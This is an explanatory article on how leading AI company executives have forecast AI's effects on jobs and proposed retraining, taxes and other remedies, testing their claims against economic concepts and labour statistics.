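# What AI company leaders have said about jobs, retraining and adaptation

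## The five executives and what they said up to 2024

Since the early 2020s, the heads of the biggest AI companies have talked publicly about what AI will do to jobs and whether workers can adapt. Five of them come up often. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells the chatbot ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the rival Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and, after Google bought it, led the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which mainly sells software and cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet).

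"Lab leader" is therefore a loose label. It suits Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose organisations exist to build AI models, but Huang sells equipment to all three organisations, and Nadella sells software to the offices whose staff are worried about their jobs.

The five executives' remarks about work mix forecasts of job loss, advice to individuals and proposals for governments. It helps to consider these separately, because someone can accept a forecast of heavy job losses and still not know what a nineteen-year-old should study, and advice that is good for one person may be useless if everyone follows it.

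### The economic ideas behind the argument

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work, even if the worker later finds another job. Retraining means learning new skills to keep a job or move to a different one. Adaptation includes retraining, but also people changing jobs and employers creating new kinds of work.

Optimists often start by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to produce. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks displacement must add up to permanent mass unemployment, but it is not much comfort to a laid-off paralegal, since the new work may not suit her, pay as well or be near her home.

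The Jevons paradox is the observation that making something cheaper to produce or use can raise total demand for the resource it depends on. The English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. In arguments about AI, the resource is human labour. Suppose AI halves the hours that programmers need for a piece of software. If the lower price leads customers to order three times as much, programmers work 50% more hours in total. If customers order only 20% more, total hours fall by 40%. Whether total hours rise or fall depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price, which differs between products.

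Comparative advantage is the principle that a less able party can still gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. For example, a lawyer and a clerk each work eight hours a day in an office that has to process 48 invoices daily. The lawyer can draft one contract or process twelve invoices in an hour. The clerk needs six hours to draft a contract and processes six invoices an hour, so the lawyer is better at both jobs. Working alone, the lawyer spends four hours on the invoices and drafts four contracts in the other four. If the clerk processes invoices all day, the lawyer can draft eight contracts.

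The clerk is worse at everything but still adds four contracts a day, because the clerk gives up less to do the invoices. In the time it takes to do twelve invoices, the lawyer could complete a whole contract, but the clerk could complete only a third of one. The extra contracts depend on the lawyer having only eight hours, which matters a great deal when the "lawyer" is software.

### Altman: tax what stays valuable

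Altman set out his early position in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which made computing steadily cheaper.) He expected software that can think and learn to take over more and more of the work people do. Power would then shift from people who live on wages to people who own companies and land. Unless public policy adapted, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today."

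The same process would make goods cheaper, because wages are the main cost at many points in a supply chain. Altman gave the example of a house built by robots on land you already own, with solar power and materials mined nearby. It would cost little more than renting the robots, and robots built by other robots would be cheap to rent. He did not look for a remedy in wages because the process that makes houses cheap also makes labour cheap.

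Altman proposed taxing companies and land. Each year, large companies would put shares worth about 2.5% of their market value into an "American Equity Fund", and owners of private land would pay in about 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would pay every adult citizen, and Altman thought the payment could reach $13,500 a year within a decade. For roughly 250 million adults, that would take about $3.4 trillion a year, which at a rate of 2.5% requires some $135 trillion of taxable companies and land. The payment therefore depended on AI first making those assets far more valuable. Altman later defended the tax ideas in a GovAI webinar with the tax economist Bill Gale, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, where the host summed up the worry as advanced AI pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero.

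Altman sounded more cheerful on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would automate some jobs entirely and create new ones that he believed would be much better. But he had not dropped the older idea. On his world tour that year he was quietly promoting the land-tax theories of the nineteenth-century political economist Henry George, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. The Senate testimony and the essay are consistent if the better jobs come first and the value of labour collapses later, which is roughly the order Amodei described in 2024.

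### Huang in Dubai: the remark and the headline

Huang's early statements were mostly advice. In late May 2023, he told graduates of National Taiwan University that AI would not take their jobs but that a person expert in AI might (Shin, 2023, *Nvidia's CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*). On this view, workers lose out to colleagues who know AI better, so they should become expert in it themselves.

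Jensen Huang's best-known remark came on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI in the United Arab Emirates, interviewed him there (*Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA*, organisers' press release, 2024). According to Coconote's machine-made transcript, *Jensen Huang on AI and Future Technologies*, Al Olama asked "what should people focus on when it comes to education?", what they should learn, and "How should they educate their kids and their societies?"

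Huang warned that his answer would sound contrary. He said that for ten or fifteen years, almost everyone on a stage like that one had called it vital for children to learn computer science and had wanted everybody to learn to program. He said "it's almost exactly the opposite" and added, "It is our job to create computing technology such that nobody has to program." He said the programming language would be human language and that everybody in the world was now a programmer. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code* has a separate transcription from the video with matching wording.

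Huang then said that people who know how to solve problems in digital biology, the education of young people, manufacturing or farming could now use computers without a programmer in between. "It is vital that we upskill everyone," he said. Al Olama then asked which university degree to choose, and Huang answered biology, especially human biology. He expected the life sciences to become a field of engineering, in which people design proteins and materials instead of having to discover them.

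Huang recommended one degree subject and separately listed four fields whose experts stood to gain. Later accounts merged the two. A clip of about a minute, which spread on X from 24 February, ended with his line about upskilling and left out the question about degrees. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* described the four fields as more valuable expertise that humans could focus on instead of coding. The HR Observer's *Jensen Huang on AI* (2024), published on the day Huang spoke, had a milder headline based on his line that everybody is now a programmer.

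The harsher headline was partly unfair. The opposite of "everybody should learn to program" could be "nobody should" or merely "not everybody needs to", and Huang's next sentence, about making programming unnecessary, fits the second reading better. But he said "almost exactly the opposite" in answer to a question about children, so a listener had some basis for taking it as advice against coding lessons. The remark wasn't a slip either, since Thubron's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids* cites a talk at Berkeley a year earlier in which Huang had already said that "literally everyone can program a computer".

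The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead disagreed with Huang, saying that people had been predicting the death of coding for over thirty years, yet there were still too few programmers. He expected AI to let more people code, much as desktop publishing had let more people design. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, partly agreed with Huang. In a post that TechSpot reproduced, he wrote that coding had never been the source of value and that problem-solving was the core skill. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that a person who knows nothing about programming can't tell when the AI has got it wrong. TechSpot also noted that Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia then controlled around 80% of the market for high-end AI hardware.

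Thubron cited a Purdue University study in which ChatGPT got more than half of a set of programming questions wrong, but that kind of objection is outdated within a few models. The reader's objection does not depend on a particular error rate, because someone still has to notice the remaining mistakes, and Huang had not explained how people with no training in programming would do that.

On 19 March 2024, a journalist at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose asked Huang whether programming would remain a useful skill. Crouse (2024), in *NVIDIA GTC 2024*, reports that he thought people "ought to learn all kinds of skills" and put coding alongside juggling, playing the piano and calculus. He said programming would not be "essential for you to be a successful person", but anyone who wanted to learn it should, "because we're hiring programmers". He thought everyone did need prompt engineering,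 the writing of instructions for an AI model, and that anybody could do it. The Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate told Crouse it was too early to quit a day job for prompt engineering. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills* called Huang's answer a clarification but judged that not much had changed, which seems right, since he had described coding as optional but kept his forecast.

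### What happened to computer science enrolment

By April 2026 Huang was recommending engineering, which he had studied himself, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says this career path will thrive* (Fore, 2026). Meanwhile, fewer American students were taking computer science. The subject had grown for years and kept its rank among majors through autumn 2024 before its first fall, according to the higher-education analysts at Encoura. In autumn 2025 the number of undergraduates taking it at four-year colleges dropped 8.1%, from about 659,700 to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

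Enrolment in computer and information science dropped more steeply the next autumn. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, reports declines of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and enrolment in health majors at four-year colleges rose 6.2%. The final figures are due in January 2027.

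The dates don't rule out an effect from Huang's advice. Many students who started in autumn 2024 had already applied when the clip spread, so the 2025 intake was the first that could really have followed him, and a lot else had changed by then. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who tracks more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 colleges, lists five other possible causes: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science as a rival subject. He cannot separate their effects with his data, and he notes that computer science has always gone through booms and busts.

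Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economists had found students moving towards fields tied to jobs with stronger recent employment and wage growth, and that computer science no longer led to such jobs as reliably as it had. Huang's advice isn't needed to explain that shift, and his remark about children is even less likely to explain the fall among graduate students. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* names visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons for a drop of roughly 26% in master's enrolment. Some of the loss also comes from students who had already chosen the subject. Of those who began a computer science bachelor's degree in autumn 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest majors, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). Huang may have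 influenced a few families, but nobody has measured his effect, and enrolment counts alone cannot show it.

### Amodei on work and meaning

Amodei first wrote about the subject at length in October 2024, as the last of five topics in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes what could go right in the five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, his term for AI that is smarter than leading experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. He pictures millions of copies running at once, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and writes that this could come as early as 2026. He is confident and specific about diseases but not about work, and he says the section on work is short because he lacks clear answers.

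Amodei begins the economic part with comparative advantage. He argues that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and each get much more done. In his account, pay then rises, new jobs appear around what AI does well, and the 10% expands until it employs almost everyone. This is harder than he makes it sound, because a worker who leaves 90% of a job to AI can do up to ten times as much work. Either customers must want about ten times as much, or the workers must find something else to do. He is relying on new kinds of work and on something like the Jevons paradox, though he doesn't name it.

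He also argues that even if AI could do everything better than people, people would keep some work as long as AI remained expensive or inefficient at certain tasks, or used very different resources from those people need. He expects people to keep work longest in the physical world. For these reasons, he thinks the human economy might still make sense "even a little past the point" at which powerful AI arrives.

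In the long run, however, he writes that AI will become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the argument no longer applies. The example of the lawyer and the clerk shows why price matters as much as ability. Suppose software could do all the lawyer's work at the lawyer's speed for two dollars an hour. It would process the 48 invoices in four hours, for eight dollars, and no office would pay the clerk more than that for the day. The clerk would still have a comparative advantage in invoices but would earn too little to pay the rent.

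The main question is whether AI gets that cheap. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the blog Noahpinion, that people could keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting humans. That limit could be computing power, or restrictions on the land and energy for data centres. If chips are scarce, the most profitable use of the software sets its hourly price, and using it for invoices would be too expensive. Smith does not promise that such limits will hold, and he fears that AI will take the land and energy that people need. Amodei assumes that AI will be cheap as well as capable, which implies that the limits will not hold.

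Amodei says a large universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, might be enough to replace wages, but he suspects it will be only a small part of the solution. He also imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to some judgement based on human values, and he allows that humans may remain economically useful in some unforeseen way. These are not concrete proposals like Altman's fund, which had a tax rate and a sum. Amodei takes heart from the earlier transitions from hunting and gathering to farming and eventually to industry, and he calls for a wider public discussion about how to organise the economy. He also warns that exploitative outcomes are possible.

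Amodei treats meaning as a separate and easier question. He observes that hardly anyone is the world's best at something, and that few people mind. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, which produce no economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better and nobody paid them for it. If he is right, a society that solved the problem of income would not also have to invent a purpose for everyone. But his examples are the pastimes of a man with a secure position, so they are weak evidence about someone who has just lost a trade and the standing that came with it. He concedes that people may draw meaning from the economic value they produce today.

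Amodei does not discuss retraining in the section, including who would pay for courses or how a displaced worker would get from a vanishing job to one in the expanding 10%. His argument gives him little reason to discuss it, because at first the labour market creates enough new work by itself, and later there is no lasting job to retrain for. In October 2024 he did not address the people caught between those two stages, who are the ones who would need help.

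## 2025: Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs and the replies to it

In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. These are the first office jobs that recent graduates usually take, in fields such as law, finance, consulting or software. He had been vague about the scale of job losses in his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*.

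The forecast period does not end until May 2030. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2026).

### How firm the forecast was

The journalists paraphrased Amodei's figures and qualified them with "could", and he attached no probability. He also described a future in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people have no job, which Axios called one very possible scenario in his mind. Companies were then using AI mainly to help people do their jobs. He was less guarded about how fast this would change, and expected companies to shift towards having AI do the job itself in "as little as a couple of years or less".

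Later accounts sometimes dropped the qualifications. By August, an article in Fortune (2025) had reported that Amodei predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs, a far bigger claim than his forecast about entry-level ones.

Amodei returned to the subject on 17 September 2025 at an Axios conference in Washington. "When an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure," he said. The change could come faster than he imagined, or slower, or "something very different could happen", according to Delouya (2025), in *AI CEO says technology ‘moving very quickly,’ could soon replace more jobs*. He thought the outcome "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic had to warn people. That could mean a probability well below 50%, since even a one-in-ten chance of serious harm can justify a warning.

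He was unequivocal about the present, however, saying of AI replacing jobs, "This is already happening." Delouya noted that unemployment had just reached a three-year high but that nobody knew whether AI had contributed.

### What the numbers require

In May 2025 the US labour force, meaning everyone with a job or looking for one, was 170.5 million people. About 7.2 million of them, or 4.2%, were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). The table applies Amodei's rates to a labour force of that size. Its last column assumes that half of all entry-level office jobs disappear, everyone who loses one stays unemployed, and nobody else loses a job.

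| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Rise from May 2025 | Entry-level office jobs that must exist at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (May 2025) | 7.2 million | none | not applicable |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 9.8 million | 19.6 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 26.9 million | 53.7 million |

The bureau does not count entry-level office jobs, but it reports that about 101 million people worked in management, professional, sales and office occupations, a broad group that includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants. Losing half of entry-level jobs would raise unemployment to 10% only if nearly a fifth of those 101 million jobs were entry-level. That is unlikely, since only 14.3 million people aged 20 to 24 had jobs of any kind. Even if all of them worked in entry-level office jobs, losing half of those jobs would raise unemployment to only about 8.4%.

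Entry-level job losses alone can't account for the 20% figure. That would require 53.7 million entry-level jobs, more than the 50.7 million employed people aged 20 to 34 in all occupations. Either many experienced workers would also have to lose their jobs, or the first losses would have to cause others, for instance because people without wages spend less. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with an economy growing at 10% a year. Axios reports that Amodei warned of losses across white-collar professions, "especially" at entry level, so he did expect them to extend beyond beginners.

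The assumption that displaced workers stay unemployed matters even more. Suppose 9.8 million jobs disappear evenly over five years, or just under two million a year, and each displaced worker finds another job after 22 weeks, the average time unemployed people had been out of work in May 2025. About 820,000 of them would then be looking for work at any one time, which would add half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. The unemployment forecast therefore depends largely on adaptation failing, because the rate would reach 10% only if the jobs disappeared in a much shorter period or displaced workers went years without finding new work.

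Half of entry-level office jobs could also vanish, leaving many graduates worse off, while unemployment stayed below 10%. The official rate does not count people as unemployed if they have not looked for work in the past four weeks, unless they are waiting to return from a layoff. A graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university is therefore not counted, and neither is one who takes a job in a café.

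### What Amodei asked for

Amodei first asked governments and AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, saying that "the first step is warn". Anthropic had set up an Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped other companies would publish similar data. Axios also listed ideas from its conversations with Anthropic and others, including briefing Congress, helping workers use AI alongside their own skills, and debating policies such as retraining.

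Amodei's most specific proposal was a "token tax". (Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process, and companies often charge by the token.) Each time an AI company made money from someone using a model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that the tax was against his own economic interest.

Axios suggested the tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion at a 3% rate would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the annual output of the US economy in 2025. Even paying $30,000 a year to each of the 9.8 million extra unemployed people in the 10% case would cost $294 billion, which requires $9.8 trillion of AI revenue a year. Like Altman's fund of 2021, the tax would pay for large transfers only after AI had made its owners very rich, and workers could lose their jobs well before that.

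In September Amodei said the government would probably have to "step in, especially during a period of transition, and provide for people", and again suggested taxing AI companies. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, argued at the same event that this "underestimates the resourcefulness of people" and of private firms. Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology companies to pay into a trust fund and called retraining the "biggest thing" for lawmakers to work on, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* (2025) reported that by December he was saying governments must prepare to help retrain workers.

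His advice to individuals was much less detailed. On 29 May 2025 he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that "ordinary citizens" should "learn to use AI" and watch for its mistakes. He also said they should follow where the technology was going, because "If you're not blindsided, you have a much better chance of adapting" (CNN, 2025). Someone who expects the entry-level jobs in a career to disappear can use a warning to choose a different career. But Amodei did not name a safe one, and he had said in the same interview that AI would get better at what everyone does, including what chief executives do.

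Some critics questioned Amodei's motives. A CNN columnist (2025) wrote that he "is also a salesman" and compared him to a soda executive claiming that soda had become good enough to ruin the economy. According to Duffy, in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass*, the futurist Tracey Follows called the message "part truth-telling, part reputation management, part market positioning, and part policy influence". A warning that a product can replace staff also advertises it to employers, which is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake. But that doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and the executives who rejected it also had products to sell.

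### Huang: more productive companies hire more people

Huang had been giving cheerful advice before Amodei's interview. In early 2025 he urged everybody to "get yourself an AI tutor right away" (Burleigh, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says everyone should get an AI tutor*). He said he worked among thousands of people who did their jobs far better than he could, yet this had never made him feel unnecessary. But those people work for him, so his experience is a poor guide to how it feels when your employer can replace you with software.

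In May 2025, at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles, Huang repeated his line from Taiwan two years earlier that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, because it leaves open how many people would lose their jobs. If one accountant with AI can do the work of five, and the firm has no more work to offer, four accountants lose their jobs to someone who uses AI.

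Huang disputed the forecast itself on 11 June 2025, at a press briefing during the VivaTech trade show in Paris. Asked about Amodei's prediction, he said he "pretty much disagree[d] with almost everything" Amodei says, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. Much of his answer was about who should build AI, and he accused Amodei of believing that the technology was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should develop it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed this and stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

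Huang accepted that everybody's job would change and some would become obsolete, but he expected many new ones because "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people". This claim applies the Jevons paradox to a company, so it holds only when sales grow faster than output per worker. Some firms will achieve that, perhaps by taking customers from rivals who then cut staff.

Huang added a condition in a CNN interview that July: "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss." He argued that productivity and employment had both risen over the past 300 years, including in the computer era, because people kept thinking of better things to build (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*).

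The historical record is good evidence against the lump-of-labour fallacy. But new ideas create jobs for people only if people are the cheapest way to carry them out. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made this point to Duffy. He agreed that the economy has always created new jobs, but said that this time "intelligent machines will be able to do the new jobs as well", and would probably learn them faster than people. Huang's long averages are also weak evidence about a five-year period, in which a generation of graduates could do badly even if employment eventually recovered.

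Huang's most concrete careers advice concerned skilled trades. He told Britain's Channel 4 News in September 2025 that the world would need hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters to build data centres and factories. Nvidia sells chips to the companies creating that demand, so he was well placed to foresee it. It is less clear whether the demand will last for a forty-year career. In July he had welcomed the prospect of AI-enabled robots filling a gap of 30 to 40 million workers in skilled labour. His advice did not say when those robots would arrive, which a teenager choosing to become an electrician would want to know.

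### Altman: whole classes of jobs, but not this forecast

Two weeks after Amodei's interview, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. He expected "whole classes of jobs" to go away, but thought the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies that had never been practical. He also expected people to find new things to do and want, as they had after the industrial revolution.

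On 24 June 2025 Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, appeared at a live recording of the *Hard Fork* podcast in San Francisco, before an audience of nearly 700, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. When asked whether he believed Amodei's prediction, Altman said, "No, I don't." Lightcap said OpenAI worked with businesses in almost every sector and had "no evidence" that they were "wholesale replacing entry-level jobs", according to Barchart. Altman still warned of "real pain" and said whole categories of jobs would disappear.

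Lightcap's evidence was relevant but narrow, because it described customers in mid-2025 and the forecast runs to 2030. It also concerned replacement, whereas Axios had described companies that stop creating jobs and filling vacancies before they replace anyone. A firm that halved its graduate intake would not count as replacing its junior staff wholesale. Altman's disagreement with Amodei was about scale and timing, since both expected some occupations to disappear.

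Altman named one such occupation, customer support, on 22 July 2025, during a conversation at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation in Washington. He said some areas would be "totally, totally gone", and he thought customer support callers would reach an AI "and that's fine", according to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer as *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*. Many headlines used the remark, but it was part of a more uncertain answer. When Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked about the labour market, he began with "no one knows what happens next" and dismissed confident predictions in general, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

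Altman expected work to continue because people would still want medical care from a human and a lawyer they could trust. He also said they "seem to want unlimited stuff" and want to feel useful. He guessed that the next century's jobs would look to us like silly games that very rich people had invented to fill their time, just as our own jobs would to someone from centuries ago. These arguments suggest that people will stay busy, but they don't show that anyone will pay them enough to live on, which was the problem he had tried to solve with his fund in 2021.

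In the same talk, Altman imagined that by 2030 an application that once cost $100,000 to write might cost ten cents, while an urgent parcel delivery might rise from $100 to $1,000, because robots able to drive, climb stairs and press lift buttons would take longer to develop. The numbers were illustrative, but the example suggests that physical work could gain value as office work loses it. That supports Huang's advice on trades, at least until the robots improve. It also makes Altman's doubts about Amodei's forecast harder to follow, because junior office workers do much of their work at a computer, where he considered the fall in costs unprecedented.

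In August Altman said that if he were graduating then, "I would feel like the luckiest kid in all of history" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*). He believed young people would adapt well, but he worried about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain, and he doubted that anyone really wants the reskilling that politicians recommend. Amodei's forecast was about people starting their careers. Both worries can be justified, because a young worker may learn faster than an older one and still be unable to find a first job to learn in.

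### Hassabis: learn the tools, and learn how to learn

Hassabis spent less time on the forecast. In June 2025, around the SXSW London festival, he told CNN that he worried less about job loss than about malicious people misusing AI and developers lacking the safeguards to control increasingly autonomous systems. He expected AI to disrupt work, but said that earlier technologies had led to new and often better jobs, and he thought society would need to find ways to share the gains. Someone could accept Amodei's figures, including 20% unemployment, and still consider an engineered pandemic worse.

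His advice was more detailed than his forecast. On *Hard Fork* in May 2025, he encouraged students to immerse themselves in the new AI tools. He still thought science, mathematics and programming were worth studying, because people who understand how the tools work can do more with them. The objection to Huang's Dubai remark was that somebody with no training in code cannot tell when the AI is wrong, and this advice addresses that problem.

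In Athens on 12 September 2025, Hassabis said the most important skill for the next generation would be "learning how to learn". He argued that people would have to keep learning throughout their careers because the future had become so hard to predict. This advice is sensible if occupations change often, but it depends on there being another occupation to learn. It is also difficult to act on, because there is no settled way to teach a general ability to learn and employers can't easily check whether an applicant has it.

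### Nadella: layoffs, unlearning and a training pledge

Nadella's own company, Microsoft, announced about 6,000 job cuts in May 2025 and roughly 9,000 more in early July. Duffy noted that Nadella had said in the spring that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code. The layoffs alone do not show how many of those jobs AI had taken over, since Microsoft was also spending heavily on data centres.

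In a memo to staff on 24 July 2025, Nadella wrote that the cuts had been weighing heavily on him. He acknowledged that they looked odd at a company that was thriving and whose total headcount had barely changed. A stable headcount after thousands of layoffs means that Microsoft was also hiring. He explained that past success guarantees nothing in the technology industry, and told employees that Microsoft's future depended on the difficult process of "unlearning" and "learning". He thanked the people who had been let go but did not say what they should learn or where it would lead.

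Microsoft had made a larger offer to the public on 9 July, a week after announcing the second round of cuts. Its new Elevate programme promised more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and non-profits. It aimed to help 20 million people worldwide earn a credential in AI skills within two years. Even if the whole sum went on those credentials, it would come to about $200 a person. That is enough for a short online course, but hardly enough to retrain a paralegal as a nurse. Because the target counts credentials, Microsoft could also meet it even if no displaced workers found jobs.

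### Which replies dispute the forecast

Only Huang and Altman rejected Amodei's forecast when asked about it. Huang argued that productive companies with new ideas hire more people, and Altman argued that human wants are endless. Lightcap added what OpenAI had seen among its customers. Neither Huang nor Altman offered a competing figure for unemployment in 2030. Hassabis leaned towards their view when he said new jobs usually follow, but he was mainly ranking risks. Nadella's memo and Microsoft's pledge did not address the forecast.

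The rest was advice to get an AI tutor, take up a trade, learn how to learn, unlearn old habits or earn a credential. All of this, like Amodei's own suggestion that people learn to use AI, could be sound even if his forecast is right. If twenty graduates apply for ten jobs, the one who uses AI best may well be hired, but there will still be ten jobs if all twenty follow the advice, unless their skills lead employers to create more.

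## 2026: Amodei's case that retraining may fail, and his proposed remedies

Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10–20% unemployment depended on displaced workers not finding other work, but he had said little about why they wouldn't. He gave his reasons in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He wrote its section on jobs partly to answer critics who thought he had fallen for the lump-of-labour fallacy.

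He repeated there that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but left out the unemployment figures. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and said people who thought he had claimed otherwise had missed the time range he gave. Yet in September 2025 he had said of AI replacing jobs, "This is already happening."

### How farm workers found other jobs

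Amodei begins with farming, where adaptation worked. Better ploughs made part of the farmer's job quicker. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole parts of it, and farmers used the time saved to produce more, so their wages rose. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. He writes that about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that the share is now in the low single digits. The workers moved to factories and later to offices.

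As machines take over a job, employment can rise or fall, depending on how much more customers want. The table starts with 100 workers who spend the whole day on the part of the job left to them, and it assumes they never have to wait for the machines.

| Share of the job done by machines | Output per worker | Workers needed if demand grows fourfold | Workers needed if demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
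| 50% | 2 times | 200 | 500 |
| 75% | 4 times | 100 | 250 |
| 90% | 10 times | 40 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 times | 4 | 10 |
| 100% | no workers needed | 0 | 0 |

When the share of a job's work done by machines rises from 90% to 99%, demand has to grow another tenfold to keep the same people employed, and at 100% no amount of demand is enough. The Jevons paradox can therefore protect an occupation for a while, but its workers eventually need a different one. Farm workers could find other work because a combine harvester can't run a factory or keep accounts.

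### Why he expects AI to be different

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same pattern. One reason is the speed of progress. He writes that in two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Anyone who starts a two-year retraining course therefore has to guess what AI will still be unable to do when they finish. He accepts that speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't rule out a recovery.

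He also expects AI to cover a very wide range of mental work, perhaps all of it. His example is entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law, which require different knowledge but similar general abilities. If AI disrupted only finance, students and graduates could switch to one of the other two fields. Suppose each field normally hires 1,000 graduates a year. If finance halves its intake, the other two can absorb the 500 people left over by each hiring 25% more. If all three halve their intakes, 1,500 graduates need work elsewhere, and retraining for another of these fields won't help them. Unlike farm machinery, AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

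His third reason is that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre coders to very strong ones, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. He fears that AI will displace people according to their general intellectual ability, which retraining is much less likely to improve than their knowledge of a trade. Those displaced could become an "underclass", unemployed or on very low wages.

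This is the weakest part of his case. A model's improvement over time doesn't show which workers will lose out, because software that codes well might also help a mediocre coder do better work. The argument also doesn't fit well with his own forecast, since new recruits at banks and law firms mostly lack experience, not ability.

Finally, Amodei expects AI companies to close the gaps that automation usually leaves for people to fill. If a machine makes widgets but someone still has to load the material, and loading takes 1% of the original effort, workers can make a hundred times as many widgets. But AI developers look for such gaps after every release, collect tasks that expose them and train the next model on those tasks. For example, they fixed image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw many people had assumed was permanent. In 2025 Amodei advised people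 to learn to use AI and watch for its mistakes, but his 2026 argument suggests that skill at catching a particular kind of mistake may be useful only until the next model comes out.

### His answers to four objections

Some critics expect most firms to take years to use what AI can already do. Amodei agrees that some will, which is why he allows up to five years for the job losses, although he thinks powerful AI could arrive in one or two. But he expects start-ups to help slow companies adopt AI, or to win their customers while employing far fewer people. A few extra years would still help with retraining, since they could give someone enough time to qualify in another occupation.

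Others say people will move into physical work, such as the skilled trades Huang recommended. Amodei replies that machines already do much of the work in manufacturing and will soon do much of the driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then control them. He thinks physical work may protect people for a while, but probably not for long. Like Huang, he doesn't say when capable robots will arrive.

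He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch. He points out that companies already use AI widely for customer service and that many people find it more patient than a therapist. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. One relative's experience with his own company's product is weak evidence, but he makes a reasonable broader point that these jobs would have to employ nearly everyone who lost other work.

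The last objection is comparative advantage, which Amodei had used in 2024 to argue that people would keep working for a while after powerful AI arrived. He now stresses that the principle could fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even tiny transaction costs could then make it pointless to hire people, and their wages could be very low.

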